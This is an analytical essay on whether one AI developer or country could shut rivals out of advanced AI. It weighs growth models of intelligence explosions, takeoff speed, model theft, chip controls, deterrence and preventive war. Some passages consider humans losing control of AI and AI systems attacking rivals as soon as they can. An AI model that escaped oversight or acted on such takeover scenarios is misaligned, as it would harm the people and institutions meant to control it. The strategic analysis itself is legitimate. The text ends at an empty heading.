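# Many competing AI models or one winner: whether a single actor can shut rivals out of the benefits of AI

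## What it would mean to shut rivals out of AI

People who study AI strategy disagree about whether the competition to build advanced AI will have a lasting winner. Some expect a single company or country to get so far ahead that it can exclude everyone else. Others expect many competing models to coexist, with the lead passing from one developer to the next. Governments already act on these expectations. Anyone who believes the first to build advanced AI will take everything has a reason to accept large risks to move faster, but that reason mostly disappears if rivals will catch up a few months later.

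### How developers make and deliver a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one. They first gather and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run those examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, for weeks or months. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are called the model's weights. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. The report puts the cost of the resources for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers also need compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips)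 whenever someone uses the model, and a growing part of recent progress has come from using more compute at that point.

The finished model is in effect a very large file of numbers, called weights, and how the developer releases it determines how easily the developer can exclude people later. Most leading developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that the model returns, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Anthropic can also stop serving that customer. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this power, since anyone with the hardware can download the weights and run them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model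 of about 1.56 terabytes, in early November 2026, as Souissi reported in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026). Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) points out that governments can count chips and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall weights after their release.

Who makes the best model in December 2026 depends on the test. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November on an index that combines nine evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues described in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Google held the top places on Arena, a site where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the week to 22 November, Meta's best model was fourth there, Fable 5.2 was seventh and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's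 Kimi K3, was twenty-second, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese technology site. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index in October, five developers, including Moonshot, each had a model that led at least one of its nine evaluations.

Artificial Analysis compares Fable 5.2 with models from sixteen developers, of which eight are American, seven are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French.

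### Poles, leads and singletons

A world is unipolar if only one independent actor controls AI near the frontier, bipolar if two do, and multipolar if many do. In a 2026 Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two simultaneous races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Today's world is multipolar if we count companies, but it looks much closer to bipolar if we count the governments to which the leading developers answer. Both counts are useful because companies can exclude people too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* raises the possibility that technology firms in a dispute could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models.

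Two further terms come largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A singleton is what Bostrom calls a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of expert positions by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, quotes that definition. A singleton need not arise through conquest, so a world government that every country had joined freely would qualify.

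Lock-out is a lasting state in which one actor keeps others from building, using or profiting from advanced AI. It requires less than a decisive strategic advantage or a unipolar world. A firm with sole control of an indispensable chip, for example, could in principle lock others out without military dominance. Neither condition guarantees lock-out, because the holder of a decisive strategic advantage might not use it, and the only developer at the frontier in a unipolar world might sell to everyone.

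### Four things a rival could lose

A rival shut out of AI can lose the ability to build frontier models, the use of them, a share of the economic gains, or military parity. It can lose one of these without losing the others.

Developers can build on an open model without training one from scratch. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin's essay for the Asia Society, recounts how Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, was embarrassed when outsiders learned that a coding model it had presented as its own was adapted from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor had not trained a frontier model from scratch, but it had one to use and a product to sell. Researchers with far smaller budgets can do something similar. The Montreal group McGill-NLP continued training a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family on 20 African languages, according to *Sovereignty by Download*, from the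 Canadian think tank CIGI. Both Cursor and the Montreal group are dependent, because neither decides whether the next Chinese model will be open, but they keep the models they have already downloaded.

A country can lose access to another country's AI models and still be able to build its own. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from Anthropic's two most advanced models at the time, as Al Majalla noted in *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War*. Chinese developers still had their own models and chips, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later. A hospital or software firm in a country without any such developer would have had to find another supplier.

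A developer can also build strong models that are used all over the world and still leave much of the money to others. By Graylin's figures, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 derivative models from them. Alibaba chose to release the weights to draw customers to its cloud computing business, and people inside the company now argue over whether wide distribution is worth the revenue it gives up. Under a lock-out, one owner would force everyone else to pay a price for access high enough to absorb most of what AI added to their output.

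Strategists fear the loss of military parity most. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, published by AI Frontiers, describes how superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might disable a rival's nuclear deterrent through cyberattacks and so end the mutual vulnerability that has kept great powers from fighting each other. A country that lost its deterrent this way could still use AI to run its factories and clinics. In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a bargain that would leave rivals in nearly this position. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China and other adversaries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in exchange for accepting a nonproliferation regime. They would lose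 parity, and presumably the right to build frontier AI, but could still use AI and share some of the gains.

Having the best models does not by itself make a country's military stronger, either. Graylin cites reports that the US military planned recent operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then 20 months old, because certification for national security work can take over a year. If the reports are right, the US military was using an old model even though the country had the strongest ones.

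### One winner, two leaders or no finish line

Aschenbrenner is also the best-known advocate of the single-winner view, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. They reconstruct it as a chain of three claims:

- AI will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Human researchers then no longer set the pace, better AI produces still better AI, and the gap between the leader and everyone else grows. Aschenbrenner wrote that in a fast enough intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".
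- The leader can turn that gap into new weapons and defences, such as coordinated drone swarms, missile defences that work against a nuclear strike, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation.
- With those in hand, the leader can stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force, and its position becomes permanent.

The argument also requires the winner to stay in control of the AI it has built. Amadori and colleagues treat the opposing view, that humanity will lose control of AI and may go extinct, as a separate doctrine. People who hold this view agree with much of the first claim but don't expect any actor to win.

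On 13 September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had urged the industry to slow down a day earlier. Trump did not say what the winner would win. According to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. Those advantages would be large, but they fall well short of permanent control over every rival. Only world domination would amount to shutting rivals out, and the LessWrong essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that talk of an "AI race" has for most of its history left open whether the stake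 was that or just another economic contest.

Some predictions that seem to describe a single winner describe a small group. An Anthropic pitch deck, which Amadori and colleagues quote from the news site TechCrunch, forecast that "companies that train the best 2025/26 models" would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Several such companies could stay ahead of the rest of the world and still compete with one another, so their customers could still choose between them.

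Many people who promote the AI race also have a financial stake in it. The investor Marc Andreessen used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the same story to seek lighter rules and military partnerships. The article acknowledges that some of them sincerely believe it. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the three claims are true.

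Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense now at Stanford, expects the United States and China to share the lead in AI. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he argues that the two countries are competing in several fields at once and that an edge in one does not automatically carry over to the others. The fields are the most advanced models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over which technologies and standards the world adopts, and the integration of AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, which lets the Americans train larger models and serve more customers. But for everyday work such as translation or routine code, Kahl already saw only a marginal difference between the two countries' best models. In December 2025, the Trump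 administration decided to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, which made a shared lead even more likely.

Kahl thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would keep selling the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker and cheaper models around the world and put AI into physical machines. The idea grew out of earlier work with Jim Mitre of RAND. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they counted at least five distinct races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

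Two leaders that cannot shut each other out of AI may still shut out everyone else. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how the United States and China build, test and govern AI. To countries such as Kenya or Indonesia, asymmetric bipolarity could look much like being shut out, unless the rivalry keeps both powers eager to supply other countries.

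A third group denies that AI competition is a race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) argue that it has no finish line, no event comparable to the Moon landing that would end the competition. They add that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its followers too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release proved that the approach could succeed, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. In the commercial market, they argue, AI products show few of the network effects that make a service more valuable to each user as others join, and that could protect a first mover. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. Advanced chip-making machines and stealth aircraft have stayed in few hands for decades because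 they depend on industrial capacity and on manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a paper.

Others in this group keep the word but change its meaning. Graylin distinguishes a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, an innovation race with many winners and a platform race that never ends. Graylin thinks Washington is running the first two while China increasingly runs the others. Drexel's *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) argues that "breakaway" dominance needs a breakthrough that its owner can defend, which is possible but unlikely while Chinese developers are only months behind. Drexel would rather Washington focus on the values that exported systems carry and on the international rules that rivals may eventually accept. Liang's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, also objects to the metaphor,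 though China has an interest in rejecting it because it is behind.

Arbel and Tokson write that a lasting military victory would require conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. Aschenbrenner's scenario allows for that kind of coercion, so the critics and the dominance doctrine are closer on this point than they sound. They disagree about whether AI would make such coercion easy and safe enough to attempt, and Arbel and Tokson would call it an abomination even if it did.

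Much of the remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to catch up. This is one of the main questions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Jake Sullivan, former national security adviser to President Biden, and Tal Feldman. If catching up is easy, they write, the contest is mostly about spreading one's systems abroad before a rival does. If it is hard, a leader has more reason to guard the inputs and know-how behind its lead. Arbel and Tokson expect catching up to stay easy, but they take seriously the possibility that self-improving AI could make a lead last. That would require the returns to each improvement to grow exponentially, whereas returns in technology usually diminish.

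## Growth models: when a lead in AI widens and when it closes

A lead in AI widens if each advance makes the next one come sooner, and it closes if advances get steadily harder to find. Researchers who model this usually start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^(1+b)

A is the capability of the leader's AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Most of the argument is about b. If b is zero, capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so every doubling takes the same time, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. Each doubling is quicker than the one before if b is above zero, and slower if b is below zero.

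### A six-month lead in three versions

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, and the leader's first doubling takes six months. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| Doublings the leader has completed | Each doubling takes 25% longer (b ≈ −0.32) | Every doubling takes six months (b = 0) | Each doubling takes 20% less time (b ≈ 0.32) |
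|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 26 |

When growth slows, the leader's last six months of work make up a shrinking share of everything it has built, so the ratio of its total to its rival's falls towards 1. When growth is steady, the leader stays exactly one doubling ahead. When growth accelerates, the leader fits more and more doublings into the same six months, and the ratio grows without limit.

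In the accelerating case, the equation reaches infinity at a definite date, 30 months after the start. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is ((T + L)/T)^(1/b), where L is the lag and T is the time left before that date. After the tenth doubling, T is about 3.2 months, so a six-month lag gives a ratio of (9.2/3.2)^3.1, or roughly 26. Few people who use the equation expect capability to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the model will start to determine growth before then.

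These numbers are illustrative. In all three columns the follower is six months behind, both because the leader had the follower's present ability six months ago and because the follower will reach the leader's present ability six months from now. But the leader can be 10 percent ahead or 26 times ahead with the same lag, so we can learn little about the gap in ability from the lag in months alone.

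The ratio also depends on what A measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have climbed in roughly a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, though both describe the same progress. Several recent models avoid having to measure intelligence by defining A as efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. A leader 26 times ahead could then run 26 times as many AI researchers on the same hardware, but would not necessarily be 26 times better at designing a drug or winning a war.

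### What copying does to the ratio

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. Real followers read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train on its models' outputs. One simple way to add this is to let the follower close a fixed share c of the gap each month, on top of its own research:

dF/dt = kF^(1+b) + c(A − F)

A is the leader's capability and F is the follower's. The ratio A/F stops growing once c × (A/F − 1) equals the difference between the leader's and follower's growth rates from their own research.

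With b at zero and equal resources, those two rates are the same, so any steady copying eventually erases the lead. A follower that copied 10 percent of the gap each month would cut the ratio from 2 to about 1.2 within a year. Copying also partly offsets the disadvantage of having fewer chips. If the leader's own research doubled its capability every six months and the follower's every twelve, the ratio would double every year without copying. With 10 percent of the gap copied each month, it would level off at about 1.6.

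Diminishing returns to research close a lead that comes from starting earlier, but not one that comes from having more compute. In the slowing case from the table, a leader that did research twice as fast as the follower at every level of capability would end up about 8.6 times ahead if the follower copied nothing.

When growth accelerates, the follower has to copy much faster to keep the lead from widening. To hold the ratio at 2 in the third column, it would have to copy about 3 percent of the gap per month after the leader's first doubling, 6 percent after the fifth and 19 percent after the tenth. Copying at a constant rate would slow the widening of the lead but not stop it. Copying at a fifth of the leader's growth rate would hold the ratio at 2 however fast both grew. Followers might manage that if their own AI did the copying, or if the leader sold each new model as soon as it was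 ready. If the leader kept its best models for internal research, copying might slow down just as growth sped up.

### How large b might be

In the growth theory that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, progress depends on the number of researchers and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. The parameter λ measures how much progress rises with the number of researchers, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, making AI more efficient has the same effect as adding researchers, and b equals λ minus β. A software-only intelligence explosion can therefore happen only if λ is larger than β.

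*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the central estimates from a working paper that Alan Chan and colleagues published at Cambridge in September 2026. That puts b at 0.39, so each doubling would take about 24 percent less time than the last, a slightly larger drop than in the third column of the table. But the uncertainty is huge, and the working paper cites one estimate of λ/β with a 90 percent credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09. If β stays at 1.01, each doubling takes about 21 percent longer than the last at the bottom of that range and less than half as long at the top. A lead would close in the first case and widen greatly within a few doublings in the second.

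Li and colleagues fit a probability curve to that interval and get a 74 percent chance that λ exceeds β. If λ does exceed β, and efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months, the median time until the equation reaches infinity is 17 months, with a 15 percent chance that it takes more than five years. They offer this as a check on their mathematics and say it doesn't validate the interval.

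The positive result depends heavily on λ. Ord gives the usual range as 1 or less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. With β at 1.01, a λ of 1 would put b just below zero, and a lead would slowly close. A higher λ may still be reasonable for AI, because research can make each AI worker more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. Ord points out that the efficiency models leave out the gain in intelligence.

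Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue for a positive b in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They read the evidence as showing that the feedback from automated research could outpace diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use a broader model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, in which advances in one field of research raise productivity in others, and higher output funds more research. With both channels at work, growth might explode even if software research alone would not be enough. The second channel creates a problem for a leader that wants to keep its AI to itself, because the easiest way to earn money for more research is to sell access.

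All of this assumes that AI does the research, which is only partly true so far. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (May 2026) reported that humans were still involved but that design cycles were getting shorter. By mid-August OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of AI agent activity for every human workday in its research organisation. Li and colleagues, who cite the figure, caution that running time is not the same as research labour and that b cannot be inferred from it.

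### What could stop the acceleration

Sceptics doubt that growth would keep accelerating for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs self-improvement to speed up over many rounds, whereas in most fields good ideas become harder to find and the slowest step limits the pace. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), describe Thorstad's paper as perhaps one of the two strongest pieces against the hypothesis.

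Testing new ideas slows AI research, because tests need chips and a training run can take months. If experiments are the bottleneck, a leader who suddenly has a million AI researchers but no more data centres may mostly have more experiments waiting to run. AI could help design better chips, but somebody still has to manufacture them. The feedback loops Ord lists range from seconds for rewriting the software around a fixed model, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the whole system and would probably soon stop producing gains.

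Ord calls the time for one trip round such a loop the generation time. If it stays above some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into a year, so capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it. With a delay of three months and their central values, capability stays finite, but the number of doublings completed still doubles about every 6.4 months. A follower six months behind would eventually have completed only about half as many doublings as the leader, so the gap can grow without limit even where a mathematical singularity is impossible.

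If the generation time does hit a floor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through phases, and a six-month lag would mean something different in each of them:

- While people set the pace, growth is exponential. With six-month doublings, the leader stays 2 times ahead.
- As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and the ratio climbs.
- Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster. If capability then doubled every month, a six-month lag would be worth a factor of 64.
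- Capability finally levels off near a ceiling, which chips, algorithms or training data might impose. A follower on the same path gets there six months after the leader and the ratio falls back to 1.

In this scenario the leader is vastly superior for a while, but it stays ahead only if it uses that time to stop the follower or if the follower's AI stops improving at a lower level. Ord allows for the second possibility, because an explosion might stall on limitations in the AI that started it.

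A leader also has other uses for its AI, such as serving customers and checking that new models are safe. In Li and colleagues' model, diverting a constant share of the automated workforce from research delays the explosion, but only a growing share can prevent it. At their central values, growth is only exponential if the leader diverts 47 percent of its AI workforce when capability reaches ten times today's level and 85 percent when it reaches a thousand times.

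Rendall and colleagues add the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change an economy. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, conclude that automating production, so that machines could make more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. A country with the best software but few factories might then do worse against its rivals than the equation suggests.

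Ord is also doubtful, and told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But a follower could be far behind even without one. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up, with a decade of progress every year and no further acceleration. In the worked example, b would still be zero and the ratio would still be constant, but capability would double ten times in six months. The leader would then be about a thousand times more capable than a follower that stayed six months behind.

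### The dispute over takeoff speed

The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Much of the debate since then has been about "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and about how many developers would go through it at the same time.

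Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the classic argument for a single winner. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), reconstructs it as follows. An AI project can expand without the waste, disloyalty and leaks that are common in large human organisations. If takeoff is fast, the leading project reaches superintelligence while its rivals are still far below that level. Even a rival that sees exactly what the leader is doing needs time to switch to the better method, and by then the leader may be able to disable it. Wu replies that the leader may get stuck and let the others catch up, and that rivals have an easier task because they only need enough capability to resist.

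In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued against the premise that takeoff would be fast. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI before superintelligence. That AI would already produce economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as superintelligence would. The first superintelligence would then appear in a world full of systems nearly as good, and its rivals would not be helpless. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an earlier note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also expected many powers to remain after a slow takeoff. A commercial developer would probably license copies of its system, and competitors would have time to catch up.

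Christiano argues against a sudden jump, but growth can accelerate without one. In 2023 Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, by economic value, to being able to do every job, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of millimetres but is still very steep. If progress is that fast, being a few months behind could matter a lot.

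According to another argument, a slow takeoff could still give one side a decisive lead. After the Industrial Revolution, weapons improved so quickly that a great power with a thirty-year lead could probably have beaten the rest of the world combined. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than that, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage, and leads of that length are common in technology.

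The weak point in this argument is how a project would keep such a lead. When everybody makes discoveries ten times faster, staying three years ahead takes ten times as many secret discoveries as before. No project makes most of the discoveries it uses. If nine-tenths of a leader's progress comes from published research, its rivals can use that research too, and the lead in months shrinks as the whole field speeds up. The argument is much stronger for a project that does a large part of the world's AI research and publishes little of it. Such a project is more plausible once AI does the research, because one company with enough chips could then make more discoveries than all the human scientists who publish.

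The speed of takeoff may matter less than both camps suppose if the leader's AI is willing to attack. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AI systems whose takeoffs last equally long, so the length of takeoff doesn't affect which one wins. The first system wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second system's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. They simply assume that the first system attacks as soon as it can.

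### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the growth equation to whole economies, with output in place of capability. In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, so an economy eight times the size of another stays that way if both grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output. Growth could then accelerate, and the larger economy would grow faster because it was larger. In this equation starting smaller is the same as starting later, so the smaller economy falls behind as the follower does in the third column of the table, and the leader's share of world output eventually passes 99 percent.

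The essay calls itself speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth very much. It then works through several objections.

The first is trade. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other countries if they traded among themselves. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and the United States alone might reach it through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

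No country is self-sufficient. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and a leader that broke off trade would have to rebuild the missing steps from scratch. Forethought imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and it would soon recover if economies were doubling every year or faster. It could also threaten to cut off trade in order to negotiate terms that kept its advantage.

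A lead gained this way might be temporary, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Forethought thinks that resources in space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that had 90 percent of world output when it became possible to collect the rest might claim 90 percent of that energy too.

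The essay also calls it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to own more than half the world's physical capital before the monopoly ended. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, so a company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months of monopoly left would have to double its number of robots and factories every month. Forethought estimated that each doubling would take closer to a year in the period just after human-level AI, although a later note in the essay says faster doubling is more likely if a software intelligence explosion comes first.

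The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that countries that are behind can catch up by copying. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had invented. AI might spread even more easily, because it is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American system might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the Germans might also keep most of the gains. Washington could forbid such sales, but that would mean giving up a lot of revenue and perhaps losing the customers to Chinese companies.

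In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that leaks would stop once AI did the research. No human would know the important secrets or be able to steal them, and AI systems would be easier to keep quiet than a whole industry of people. On that view, even a small country with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is plausible for research secrets, but it doesn't address robots and other machines, which a buyer can take apart.

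Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would resist because they want to sell abroad, and many voters would dislike cutting off other democracies. Forethought therefore thinks the most likely attempt is by a coalition of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

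## Strategic arguments: whether a leader could and would exclude others

To shut rivals out, a leader in AI, even one whose lead is growing, must also keep them from stealing its models, deny them the chips and know-how to build their own, survive any attempt to stop it by sabotage or war, and turn its better AI into power before they catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine most of these steps. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They accept much of the case for racing, including that very advanced AI might let its owner dominate the world. But they think the first country to build AGI is less likely to gain that ability than advocates of racing assume.

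One reason for doubt is that the leader must succeed at all four steps. If the steps were independent and it had a 70 percent chance at each, its chance of completing all four would be 24 percent. But the steps depend on each other. An intelligence explosion that took only weeks would leave rivals little time to steal, copy or attack, so a leader that managed one step would probably manage the rest, while a leader whose progress was slow would probably fail at several.

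### Keeping models and chips out of rivals' hands

Security specialists grade AI developers' security on a five-level scale, and a developer at level five can withstand the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the leading companies at level two or three in 2025, and thought they could not reach level four or five within a few months. A state that stole the weights of the leader's model would have that model the same day, without paying to train it.

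How much one theft helps depends on how fast the leader's AI is improving. If it improves slowly, a stolen copy could keep the thief close for a year. If it doubles in capability every month, the copy is out of date within weeks, and the thief has to steal again or use the stolen AI for research, which takes skill and a lot of compute. A state with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

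The leader's own AI might find and repair the security weaknesses that thieves use, though nobody knows whether AI will end up helping attackers or defenders more. Better security also takes time and effort, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a developer who tried to close all its security gaps soon would become much less competitive, so the leader may have to give up part of its lead to protect the rest.

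A rival can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. Anyone who can buy access to the stronger model can try this.

Withholding chips might keep a rival behind for a long time without keeping it from any particular ability for good. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the supply chains for the best AI chips as so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. But a rival could block the leader's supplies too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that algorithms and chips keep improving, and that developers are learning to spread training across many sites. Any given level of capability therefore needs fewer large data centres over time, and a country without them will eventually reach today's frontier. The leader benefits from the same improvements, so the rival might still be behind.

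### Turning capability into power

Suppose AI capability comes in numbered levels. Advocates of a race seem to expect that at some level, say 30, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below, even a rival at level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that the owner of level-30 AI could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If they are right, being first matters much less than being far ahead.

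They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful across most of the economy. In the view they draw from this history, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so a country with brilliant weapon designs might still wait years for factories to build them.

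Nuclear-armed rivals are even harder to attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear, and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, expects that countermeasures could defeat such an attack and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

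Hendrycks and Khoja answer that speed matters more than any single weapon. A country with far better AI could develop and field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond to the old ones. This is a good reply only if AI speeds up manufacturing as well as design. Rendall and colleagues are wary of confident predictions either way. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

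The leader also has to stay in control of its AI. A very fast intelligence explosion would put the leader furthest ahead of its rivals, but people would have little time to check each generation of AI before it built the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that the speed that makes a decisive advantage possible also makes it more likely that no human will hold that advantage.

### How the fear of losing drives states

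A rival that expects to lose everything may attack before the leader secures its advantage. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes such fears hard to settle, because governments can count missiles and aircraft but have no reliable way to measure AI capability. Two countries could each believe they would win a war, and even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

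Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that anyone would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. These reasons would weaken if one side could see that the other's AI was already in an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the dispute over its status could lead to war even without AI.

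Fear also affects how carefully countries build AI. Officials who see losing the race as intolerable might accept a large risk of losing control of their own systems. Aschenbrenner argued instead that a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down and make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either gives in to American pressure or loses a war in which American losses are acceptable to Washington. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

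They see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom they quote, says the claim that it is comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. But a country that believes its rival is racing has a reason to race too, so the belief could start a race.

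### Threatening to sabotage a rival's bid

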